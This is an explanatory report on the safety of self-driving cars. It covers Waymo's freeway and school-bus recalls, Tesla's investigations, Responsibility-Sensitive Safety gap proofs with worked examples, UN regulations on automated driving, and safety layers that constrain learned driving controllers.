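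The dates in the last two rows come from the second recall, which Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* and Wilkins (2026) describes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. By 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy beyond keeping its cars off freeways.

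### What changed between the recalls

The entries continued after the June update. It is less clear whether the update reduced them, because the fleet and the roads it drove on had changed in the meantime.

First, the June recall covered only vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall covered 4,488 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation. A newer system could bring back an old fault, because a fix tuned to one set of sensors may not suit another. But Wilkins reports that the autumn entries involved both generations, so the newer system can't account for all of them.

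Waymo also expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August, according to Engadget. More freeway driving means more closures, so a fair comparison requires the number of closures the cars encountered before and after the update. If they encountered 1,000 in the spring and entered 13, then encountered 5,000 after the update and entered 11, the rate would have fallen from 1.3 to 0.22 per cent. If they encountered only 500 after the update, the rate would have risen to 2.2 per cent. The reported details of the two recalls do not include the number of closures encountered. The 13 spring entries may also be an incomplete count, because Waymo's committee acted on "these and other events".

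The software also changed on 6 November, and perhaps at other times. A later release could have weakened the June fix, which is plausible given the earlier results on retraining. But the simplest reading of the three entries on 9 November is that the June update never fully solved the problem. Cars had driven through cones in May, the June update was supposed to improve the recognition of work zones, and cars again entered lanes closed with cones three days after another update to reduce exposure to closed lanes.

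The fix did not ensure that cars recognise coned-off lanes and stay out of them, and there is not enough evidence to tell whether it made them enter less often. The DMV applied a standard close to requiring that cars stay out entirely. According to CBS News, it noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action.

### Many cars, one mistake

The spring entries fell on only three days, with five cars on one day and seven on another. Cars with the same software respond to the same scene in nearly the same way, so seven of them may well misread the same cones within a day. Seven human drivers rarely would, although people do follow each other into mistakes.

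Statistical estimates from road testing often treat miles as independent, but repeated passes through the same road works are not. If 1,000 robotaxis pass one set of cones safely, that is good evidence that others will too, but only weak evidence about the next set. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that cars enter road works in at most one of every 1,000 layouts requires about 3,000 different layouts without an entry, however many cars pass each one. The layouts must also resemble those that the fleet will meet later.

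Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries into closed lanes, so they do not add to its count of injury crashes. The published comparison also excludes freeways. A fleet can have an excellent average safety record on city streets and still repeatedly fail to recognise a closed lane, even though construction workers behind the cones depend on it doing so every time.

The filing doesn't identify which component failed. Recordings of careful drivers may have lacked examples of recovery, since such drivers seldom enter closed lanes. But the fault could also lie in components that don't learn by copying drivers. An object detector trained on labelled images could miss a cone, or a hand-set priority could be wrong.

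### Buses, floods and a hidden police officer

Three other recalls involve different kinds of fault. In the school-bus case, Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still on or the stop arm was still out. The cars had responded to the bus, so the problem was not simply that it was unfamiliar. NHTSA limits the fault to software released between August and November 2025, and the filing discusses the feature for letting priority vehicles through, so the most likely explanation is a side effect of an update.

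The evidence that this fix failed is stronger than in the freeway case, though still incomplete. Most of the violations in NHTSA's current investigation happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Again, the number of violations needs to be compared with the number of stopped buses the cars met before and after the fix.

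The flooded-road recall looks more like the result of a wrong priority. On faster roads, a car might detect water too deep to cross, slow down, and drive on into it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Better recognition alone would not have solved the problem, because the car had already detected the danger. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, and as interim measures Waymo limited driving in bad weather and changed its maps. These measures narrow the operational design domain, so they can work well even if the driving system learns nothing about floods.

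Waymo filed a recall about manual traffic control on the same day in November as the second freeway recall. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. A policy that reacts only to the current image is prone to this fault because it does not retain an instruction once the person giving it is hidden. It is not known whether Waymo's software failed for that reason. The company had completed the update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

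### Tesla and learning from its customers

Tesla's fleet tests learning from drivers more directly than Waymo's does. In early 2024 Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which it described as one end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips. The network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. Tesla can collect clips from its customers' cars, so it has access to far more ordinary driving than a company that relies on its own safety drivers.

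"End-to-end" describes how Tesla's network turns images into driving, not how Tesla trains it. A developer can first train such a network to imitate human drivers, then adjust it using a score for safe driving. Tesla has published much less about its training than Waymo has, so outsiders can't tell how much of the network's current behaviour comes from imitation.

In May 2021 Tesla also began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America without radar, leaving them to rely mainly on cameras. Radar provides a second measurement of distance, which fog and glare affect much less. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes with Full Self-Driving engaged in poor visibility, including sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigation does not establish that radar would have prevented the crashes, and Tesla changed much of its software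 between removing radar and those crashes.

A second investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns Teslas that ran red lights or drove into oncoming lanes with the software engaged. A cloned policy could have learned this from drivers who break the rules, but it could also have misread a signal, and footage of the violations alone would not show which was the cause.

Until recently, nearly all of this driving had a person in the driver's seat who was responsible for taking over. Tesla has since put its own robotaxis on the road. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab, a Tesla robotaxi, one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The timing reflects the regulator's attention more than the vehicle's crash rate, which can't be measured from one day of driving.

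Tesla's published safety figures are hard to compare with Waymo's. Tesla reports miles between crashes for cars with a supervising driver, so the figures measure the driver and the software together. Suppose the software alone would crash once in 100,000 miles and the driver prevents 99 of every 100 crashes. The published figure would then be 10 million miles between crashes, 100 times what the software would achieve alone.

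The mix of roads also affects the crash rate, since customers choose when to switch the system on and may choose easy stretches. The definition of a crash affects it just as much. Waymo publishes its mileage by location and a list of its crashes, so other researchers can repeat its calculation. When IIHS compared driverless cars from several companies, it could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. A comparable figure for Tesla would have to count only driverless miles and use a human benchmark for the same streets.

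### What the companies claim

Waymo states that its system is "better than humans at avoiding crashes that result in injuries". This is an average-case claim, and the evidence for it is strong for surface streets in five areas up to June 2026. The company adds that a better crash rate does not by itself make a car safe enough.

Waymo bases that judgement on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a developer prepares before release. The aim is to "formally determine absence of unreasonable risk", where "formally" refers to a documented process with acceptance criteria, not a proof. The claim is not a worst-case guarantee. It would be a probabilistic guarantee only if it came with a number and a stated level of confidence, and the public description gives neither. Its meaning depends on what somebody considers unreasonable. Waymo approved driverless freeway service through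 this process, and a year later the DMV called that service an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Waymo also expects its process to produce similar results as the company expands into new areas. This is a forecast, because it applies an average from roads the fleet has driven to roads it hasn't. The move onto freeways shows that such a forecast can be wrong in one respect even while the injury figures stay good.

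Waymo argues from its low crash rate that its cars can handle "many of the challenging situations" that people face. The argument is sound, but it would not show that the cars can handle all of them, because a situation that comes up once in ten million miles has almost no effect on the average crash rate.

The company has more direct evidence from simulating its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are valuable evidence about fatal crashes that people cause, but the sample cannot include crashes that only a robotaxi would cause, since every crash in it began with a human driver.

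Like Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, Tesla claims that its technology is safer than human drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times. This is also an average-case claim, and there is still no matched comparison like Waymo's for driverless Teslas.

Before Waymo's cars can return to California freeways, the DMV requires the company to provide evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. CBS News reports no numerical threshold. Waymo could offer a low measured rate of entry into closed lanes, or it could try to show that its cars will always stay out under stated conditions, such as when the cones are visible and no more than a certain distance apart. The second option would require a proof, which would still depend on a detector that finds the cones.

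## Proofs that rest on assumptions about other road users

A worst-case safety proof shows that a vehicle following a given rule stays safe as long as the stated assumptions hold. Human driving data mainly informs those assumptions, such as how hard the car in front might brake, and the proof does not depend on the vehicle imitating human drivers.

### A duty not to cause the crash

No driver can rule out every crash, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a weaker goal in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The vehicle should never cause a crash and should allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

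RSS is a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case, but RSS defines it with formulas. It starts from five common-sense rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

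The formulas also have to permit normal driving. Most people would consider a vehicle careful if it changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust, but in heavy traffic it might never change lanes.

### The gap behind another car

The first rule becomes a minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the following car and w is the speed of the car in front. During its response time ρ, the following car accelerates at no more than a. It then brakes at no less than b. The car in front brakes at no more than B. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero.

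Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour). The following car takes 1 second to respond, accelerates at no more than 2 metres per second squared during that second, and then brakes at no less than 4. The car in front brakes at no more than 8.

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | Travel during the response time at the original speed | 25 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra travel if the car is still accelerating | 1 m |
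| (v + aρ)²/(2b) | Braking distance from 27 m/s | 91 m |
| −w²/(2B) | Distance the car in front covers while it stops | −39 m |
| Total | Minimum gap | 78 m |

Comparing the two stopping points is enough because, once the car in front is the slower of the two, the gap can only shrink until both have stopped. The smallest gap therefore comes either at the start or at the end.

A gap of 78 metres is about 3.1 seconds of travel, longer than many drivers leave. The example is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes the following car speeds up for a full second and then brakes half as hard as the car in front. A vehicle that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared or more would need only 30 metres.

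### Why the proof covers a drive of any length

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The vehicle must then make the "proper response" defined by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. During the response time it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that it must brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or the vehicle has stopped. A stopped vehicle must stay where it is while the gap is too small.

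The proof that this prevents a rear-end collision is by induction. The car starts at rest and moves off only when the gap is safe. The gap must become dangerous before the car can hit the one in front, and at that moment it is exactly the distance at which the formula guarantees that braking will prevent a collision. The proper response therefore ends, without a collision, in either a safe gap or a stationary car. The same argument then applies again from either state, for as long as the drive lasts.

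The argument does not depend on the number of decisions in the drive, because the vehicle only has to respond correctly to the present gap. Errors therefore do not accumulate, whereas in the theorems on imitation an early error could lead to more errors later.

When several cars are nearby, a vehicle following RSS works out the proper response to each one separately, then obeys the strictest limits. This works because the responses don't conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, this could conflict with braking for the car in front, and the proof would have to cover all the cars together.

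A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so the vehicle responds in whichever direction became unsafe last. On a road with parallel lanes, no collisions happen if every car responds properly, an outcome Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". A single RSS car among ordinary drivers is guaranteed only not to run into the car in front, provided that car keeps within the assumed limits. If another driver fails to respond properly, the RSS car must take evasive action if it can do so without endangering anyone else, but this may not be possible.

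### When one of the limits is wrong

Changing a single value changes the required gap by tens of metres.

| Assumption at 25 m/s | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| Original values | 78 m |
| Own braking falls to 3 m/s² on a wet road | 108 m |
| Own braking falls to 3 m/s², and the car in front brakes by at most 6 | 95 m |
| Original values, but the car in front stops instantly | 117 m |

Suppose the vehicle keeps the 78-metre gap on a wet road, where it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared. If the car in front still brakes at 8, and the vehicle accelerates at the maximum allowed rate for its full response time, it hits the car in front, which has already stopped, at 30 miles per hour. The proof is still valid, but it assumes the vehicle can brake harder than it can on this road.

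The same can happen when the other driver breaks an assumed limit. If the car in front brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the following car hits it at about 18 miles per hour. A crash isn't certain, because the following car might stop in time if it reacts faster or brakes harder than the formula requires.

A cautious developer could set B very high to allow for a car ahead hitting a stationary lorry, which would stop it almost instantly, faster than any brakes could. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this extreme because the vehicle would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. Other drivers would also pull into a gap of 117 metres, and each one could make the situation dangerous again and force the vehicle to brake.

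The three researchers suggest different values for dry, wet and icy roads. The vehicle then has to identify correctly which kind of road it is on, and the proof doesn't establish that it will.

### A running child and a hidden one

The RSS rules for pedestrians are much like those for cars, but with different parameter values and an order of priority. On a residential street, the pedestrian has priority. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may drive at normal speed on the assumption that the pedestrian will wait. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS.

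Someone running at 10 kilometres per hour needs about 5 metres to stop, assuming the same half-second delay and the same acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared as in the earlier example of a standing pedestrian. (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give roughly 15 metres, which doesn't follow from those values.) Under RSS, a car may cross the runner's path if the runner is further away than the stopping distance. If the runner is a child who never looks up and runs into the car, the child is responsible under RSS.

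That is a poor description of how children behave, though it may be a defensible way to assign blame. A guarantee that the vehicle is never at fault is weaker than one that it never hits anyone who runs into the road, and a parent would care more about the second.

To cover children behind parked cars, a proof also needs an assumption about how fast a child might emerge. If the vehicle had to allow for the fastest possible road user in every hidden spot, it could hardly drive in a city.

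The proof also assumes that the vehicle measures distances and speeds correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think recordings can support this assumption, because the driving policy affects whether sensors detect a car much less than it affects how other people react. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough for a target of one fatal accident per billion hours, if the vehicle has separate sensing systems that fail independently. That amount would not be enough if fog or an odd-looking obstacle made the systems fail together.

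### Choosing the limits from recorded traffic

A developer can fit RSS to recorded driving in two ways that have opposite effects. The developer can set B above nearly all the braking in the recordings, or choose values that reproduce the gaps people normally leave, so that the vehicle fits in with surrounding traffic.

The measurement errors that Kurenkov and colleagues found make it hard to identify extremes in recorded driving. For example, an assumed braking limit of 6 metres per second squared looks clearly wrong in Argoverse 2 and perfectly safe in DeepUrban.

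Even error-free recordings mostly show how hard people chose to brake. A car that can brake at 9 metres per second squared might never exceed 3 in a month of commuting. Brake tests on a track are better evidence of the physical limit, though they can't show how often drivers reach it.

Fitting the formula to the usual gaps has a different drawback, because the proof would still be valid but would not cover ordinary emergency stops. A driver who follows 2 seconds behind at 25 metres per second leaves 50 metres. With the original values for the following car, that gap is safe only if the car in front brakes by no more than about 4.7 metres per second squared, which ordinary emergency stops exceed. Some of the recorded gaps are also illegally short, as Esterle and colleagues found.

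In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on such assumptions. For a set of common driving scenarios, it lists the kinds of reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must take into account, such as how hard the car in front may brake, but it doesn't set the values. One developer could assume the car in front brakes at no more than 6 metres per second squared, while another could assume a maximum of 8. With the other values unchanged, the first developer's car would keep a gap of 65 metres and the second's would keep 78.

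### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers one narrow kind of automated driving, in which a system keeps a car in its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It originally limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour, and the amended version allows up to 130. A human driver must be available to take over, and the regulation gives road works and approaching emergency vehicles as examples of events that may require this.

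The regulation requires that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To help separate preventable crashes from unpreventable ones, it describes two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, these models apply to three kinds of motorway event: another car cuts in, the car in front brakes, or the car in front changes lanes and reveals a slower vehicle.

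*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes how the first model responds to a car cutting in.

1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 metres either side of the centre of its lane without any reaction.
2. Once it goes further, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
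3. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.
4. Braking takes 0.6 seconds to reach its full strength of 7.6 metres per second squared.

These values determine what the law can expect of an automated vehicle. If the other car leaves its wandering zone when a collision is 2 seconds away, the modelled driver starts braking with 0.85 seconds left. That avoids the crash only if the cars are closing at less than about 8.6 metres per second, or 19 miles per hour. Under this model, a cut-in that also leaves 2 seconds but has a higher closing speed is unpreventable.

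The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, estimates how serious the threat is and adjusts how hard the vehicle brakes, instead of using a single threshold of this kind.

The regulation gives no sources for the first model's values, according to Olleja and colleagues, although the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association has published some background. The only earlier assessment they found had applied both models to highD, the drone recordings of ordinary motorway traffic. They therefore tested the models on 38 near-crashes from a US study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers. In each, another car cut in and the volunteer braked just in time. The researchers reconstructed each event and reran it with each model in the volunteer's place.

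| The model's braking, compared with the volunteer's | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Later, with a crash | 3 | 0 |
| No braking at all | 4 | 0 |

The first model crashed three times where ordinary volunteers had not, so a regulator who relied on it could class those crashes as unpreventable. The second model avoided every crash, but Olleja and colleagues suspect it is too sensitive to small sideways movements, and a car that brakes at every such movement endangers the car behind.

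The test is somewhat unfair to the models because it includes only events in which the human driver avoided a crash, and a model might have succeeded in some of the cases where people crashed. But the 685 events from which the researchers drew their sample included only three crashes, so leaving those out probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The researchers also excluded distracted drivers and drivers who steered away, so the sample is small and covers only one kind of emergency.

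The regulation also sets minimum following distances at low speeds, such as 26.7 metres at 60 kilometres per hour in the text reproduced by Lexploria, a legal research service. At that speed, RSS would require 44 metres with the original example values and 17 metres with the quicker vehicle's values. Whether the legal distance is safe in the worst case therefore depends on the same disputed values.

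### The UN's global rules and their human standard

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports. Countries approved identical texts under two treaties. The 1958 agreement allows a vehicle produced in one member country to go on sale in the others without further checks. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the text adopted under it as UN Regulation No. 185. The United States, China and Canada voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

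The secretary of the UN working party behind the rules told reporters that he expected them to take effect in January 2027. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that under the 1998 agreement, each country still has to decide through its own process whether to adopt the text. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin says the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations.

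The January draft required an automated vehicle to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. That standard is stricter than matching the average human driver and harder to measure.

Under the rules, manufacturers define this careful driver themselves. Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the phrase is a general comparison, and manufacturers should explain how they apply it. They may use either a model of a reference driver or a description of good behaviour, with no preference between the two. The working party planned to refine the guidance for its September 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical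 Regulation* (2026).

One sentence in the draft reads like a worst-case requirement: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". But Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical performance limits. Manufacturers use a safety case to show compliance, and in it they must argue that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. They can support that argument with simulations, track tests and road tests, so a vehicle can meet the rules without a mathematical proof of its safety.

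### Contracts instead of probabilities

RSS assumes a limit on how hard the car in front will brake instead of estimating how likely it is to brake hard. Cheng and colleagues propose a more general version of this idea, called assume-guarantee contracts, after finding that learned forecasts fail for rare behaviour. In these contracts, each road user promises to behave in a certain way as long as the others keep their promises.

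For example, a driver on a motorway may slow down, apparently to let another car join. The contract forbids that driver from then speeding up and hitting the joining car. In return, the joining driver must not mislead anyone. The joining car can therefore plan around the other driver's apparent intention without estimating the probability of a trick.

The rear-end formula fits the same pattern. The car in front must not brake harder than B. Given that limit, the car behind must not hit it, so the driver in front can brake without worrying about the car behind. Each requirement is an assumption needed in the proof for another car, so the proofs fit together down a whole line of traffic.

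Cheng and colleagues describe this as trading one challenge for another. Instead of learning limits that people obey with a high probability, researchers have to write rules that people "must surely obey". A manufacturer could program automated vehicles to obey such rules, but human drivers have not agreed to them, and some slow down and then change their minds.

The problem of rare behaviour therefore remains, because we still need to know how often people break the contract. By the rule of three, showing that they break it at most once in 100 million independent ten-second periods would take about 830,000 hours without a violation.

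Counting how often people break a stated rule is still easier for a developer than accurately forecasting every path a car might take. The counts also show which rule people break most often.

### How much of real driving a proof covers

Part of the disagreement over such proofs is about the meaning of "safe". If a drunk driver crosses the centre line and hits a careful driver, most people would still say the careful driver drives safely. On this view, a proof should show that the vehicle does not cause crashes, and the law should deal with the people who do. Guaranteeing that no harm ever happens near the vehicle would require control over everyone else on the road.

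A developer could then build the argument in layers. Engineers have already proved that some small operating-system cores never lock up or overrun their memory. Reliability testing supplies failure rates for sensors and brakes, and RSS covers the driving decisions. The argument would combine a worst-case proof about those decisions with a limit on the probability that the proof's assumptions fail. The developer would also need a way to make a neural network obey the RSS rules.

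The main objection is that the model simplifies real roads too much. A car following RSS can crash even when its sensors work. It may misjudge its grip on ice or misinterpret the layout of a junction, or a pedestrian may do something that the model treats as unreasonable.

RSS does address these things. It has rules for pedestrians, junctions and car parks without lanes, and a lower braking value can represent ice. But including the road's grip in the formula doesn't give the vehicle a measurement of the current grip. The objection therefore overstates what RSS leaves out, though it is largely right about what the proof establishes on a real street.

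Causation is also harder to define outside the model. If a car slides on oil from an overturned lorry, the lorry driver may be to blame. If it slides on ice, the council may be to blame for not salting the road, or the car may have been going too fast. Engineers can write down one rule for assigning blame and prove that the car complies with it, but a court may prefer another.

A deeper problem is that the assumptions may not hold for road users nobody thought to include, such as a new kind of scooter or a kangaroo, which doesn't move like a dog. To stay safe, the vehicle has to detect when something falls outside its assumptions. Software that detects novelty compares each new scene with a learned description of familiar ones, so it misses a new object if that description makes the object look familiar. Nobody knows how to rule this out, so it appears that safety can't currently be proved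 in a world where new things can always turn up.

Supporters of proof can concede this and still defend a narrower claim. A proof that a program never overruns its memory is useful even though it doesn't stop a fraudster from talking an employee out of a password. Similarly, a proof that the vehicle always keeps a safe gap under stated conditions would remove one cause of crashes, but not the others.

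The Waymo cases involving closed freeway lanes show how much protection the narrower claim could offer. A proved rule against entering a lane that the vehicle has identified as closed would stop a car that recognised the work zone but prioritised other hazards, but the rule would never apply if the car failed to recognise the cones.

The assumptions also need checking for as long as the vehicle is in use. A fleet could record every time a car ahead brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared. If this happened often, the developer could raise the assumed limit to 10, which would increase the minimum gap at 25 metres per second from 78 metres to 86.

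## Safety layers and verified learned controllers

A neural network trained on recorded driving won't reliably follow a rule that has a safety proof, such as the minimum gap in RSS. A developer can enforce the rule with a safety layer, a separate component that checks each action the network proposes and replaces it if it breaks a safety condition. Alternatively, the developer can prove properties of the learned controller itself, which so far has meant keeping the controller small or restricting how it learns.

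### Letting through only safe actions

*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) describes a safety layer developed at Bosch. An action counts as safe if it leaves the car at least one later manoeuvre that avoids every collision, whatever the surrounding drivers do within assumed limits on their speed and acceleration.

1. The network proposes a forward and a sideways acceleration.
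2. The layer divides all the accelerations available to the car into a grid of small boxes.
3. For the centre of each box, it calculates the emergency stops and swerves that could follow, and compares them with the areas that other cars could reach. This gives the clearance left in the worst case.
4. A limit on how fast the clearance changes with acceleration extends the result from the centre to the whole box.
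5. If the proposal lies in a safe box, the car carries it out. If not, the layer moves it into the nearest safe box.

To illustrate step 4, suppose the acceleration at the centre of a box leaves 1 metre of clearance, and the clearance changes by at most 2 metres for each change of 1 metre per second squared. Every acceleration within 0.5 metres per second squared of the centre is then safe too. Looking further ahead requires smaller boxes. If differences grow by 5 per cent per decision, they are about 11 times as large after 50 decisions, so the boxes have to be about 11 times smaller in each direction.

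The layer also stores the manoeuvre that made the last action safe, and the car carries it out if no box passes at the next decision. A car that starts with a safe action therefore always has a safe action available, by the same kind of induction as in RSS.

Geiger and Straehle tested the layer on about 1,500 trajectories from a straight section of motorway in highD. A policy controlled one car, and the others repeated their recorded movements. The policies were trained by adversarial imitation, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the policy's driving from a human's, and the policy is trained to make the two harder to distinguish. Without the layer, the controlled car crashed or left the road in 11 to 13 per cent of runs. When the training included a penalty for collisions, the rate was 11 to 22 per cent. With the layer, it was zero to two decimal places. The layer made the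 imitation slightly less accurate, with an average distance from the human's path of about 0.6 metres over four seconds, compared with about 0.45 without it.

The layer had the same effect on a policy that had trained without it. The guarantee therefore comes from the layer and its assumptions, and the recordings only make the driving look human. The layer assumes that the car accelerates exactly as its model predicts, and the simulation is built to make this true. It also assumes that vehicles behind the car can be ignored. Geiger and Straehle removed vehicles from the simulation once they were behind the policy's car, because a driver who deliberately rammed it from behind could make most starting positions unsafe. An emergency stop on a motorway can therefore count as safe even if a lorry is following closely.

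### Ninety-five per cent fewer collisions

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) at Toyota's Woven Planet tested a simpler safety layer on public roads. They trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco, and added a hand-written fallback layer that checks each planned path. The layer rejects paths that the car can't physically follow, that break certain traffic rules, or that come too close to the positions another network predicts for other road users. If it rejects a path, it generates simple alternatives, such as keeping a steady speed or stopping, and picks the acceptable one closest to the original plan.

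The researchers compared the planner with and without the layer in simulations based on 80 hours of other recordings.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The safety layer reduced collisions by 95 per cent, to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, which is still one every 217 miles. This count includes passing within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, so it isn't comparable with human crash rates. The percentage also depends on how often the planner collided without the layer. If a worse planner had 915 collisions per 1,000 miles without the layer and the same 4.6 with it, the reduction would be 99.5 per cent, but the car would be no safer.

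A guarantee would have to state the conditions under which no collision can occur. SafetyNet's safety layer can't do that because its check relies on a forecast. In one simulated failure, the car was driving close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer didn't limit how close the car could get to the line or fully allow for forecast errors, so the fallback path left too little room.

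Vitelli and colleagues then tested the combined system over more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control 7.9 per cent of the time. At the simulated collision rate, a car would have an even chance of finishing the test without a collision, so the test adds little evidence about safety. It does show that the system can merge, give way to pedestrians and get round parked cars in a busy city.

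### Why a penalty isn't a gate

Some developers put the safety rule into training instead, so that nothing needs to intervene on the road. Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021) did this at Siemens in *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, using recordings of a person driving a Toyota Prius on a highway-like road. Their network plans a smooth curve by choosing a few control points. The curve always stays inside the smallest convex shape that contains those points, so the whole path is inside the lane if that shape is.

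The proof holds for the curve, but nothing forces the network to output suitable points. Training only adds a large penalty when it doesn't. On a bend, even points inside the lane may not be enough, because a straight line between two of them can cut across the inside edge.

In simulation, an ordinary cloned policy drifted out of its lane within seconds, while the penalised one stayed in its lane. The penalised policy still broke a safety limit in three of the artificial test scenarios, when the car in front drove near the slowest speed tested. A penalty makes violations rarer in situations like those in the training data, but a gate is needed to rule them out in other situations.

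### A cruise controller that failed its check

Verifying the controller itself works best when the controller is simple. *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data* (Lin, Verwer and Dolan, 2019) describes a learned controller that switches between a few modes. In each mode, a formula sets the acceleration from the gap, the relative speed and the car's own speed. The numbers in the formulas come from recordings of people following other cars.

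They checked it with SpaceEx, a program that calculates a set containing every state a system can reach. If that set contains no collision, none is possible in the model. The car in front could do anything within stated limits, which on the highway were a speed of 22 to 33 metres per second (49 to 74 miles per hour) and braking of no more than 4 metres per second squared.

Lin and colleagues attribute the purely learned controller's failure to the recordings, which contained no near-collisions and so no emergency braking. A simplified version with one mode never brakes harder than about 1.7 metres per second squared, even when closing at full speed on a stationary car.

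They then added a state in which the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared whenever the gap falls below a set following time, such as two seconds. With this state, the controller passed verification, and so did a follower that chose its acceleration at random but had the same braking rule. The proof therefore does not depend on the human data, which only determines how the car drives when the rule is inactive. In those conditions, the controller matched the recorded drivers' speed more closely than a conventional cruise controller or an ordinary neural network did, and adding the braking state did not worsen the match over whole trajectories.

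The highway model assumes that the car in front never drops below 49 miles per hour, so the proof doesn't cover a familiar motorway danger, the back of a traffic jam. At 33 metres per second, a two-second gap is 66 metres, but stopping at 4 metres per second squared takes 136 metres. A car that started braking 66 metres from a stationary queue would hit it at about 53 miles per hour. The model also leaves out reaction delay, because SpaceEx couldn't track past values.

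### A certificate for steering

Closed-loop stability is easier to prove than freedom from collisions. In *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to steer by imitating an optimising program that plans ten steps ahead, rather than human drivers.

The certificate is based on a number, V, calculated from the car's offset from its path, its heading error and how fast both are changing. V is zero when the car is exactly on course. If V shrinks at every decision, the car returns to its path after any disturbance. The method checks this condition by testing whether the largest eigenvalue of a matrix is negative. Training adds a penalty that becomes very large as the eigenvalue approaches zero. If an update still produces a network that fails, the method replaces it with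 the nearest network that passes. Only networks that pass may drive the car to collect new data for DAgger.

On a model car travelling at 0.15 metres per second round an indoor track, the best of six networks had a typical sideways error of 3.9 centimetres, compared with 5.7 for plain behaviour cloning. The network that copied the optimiser's steering most closely ranked only fourth, at 4.7 centimetres. Vu and colleagues report that all six networks passed the test, including the one trained by plain behaviour cloning.

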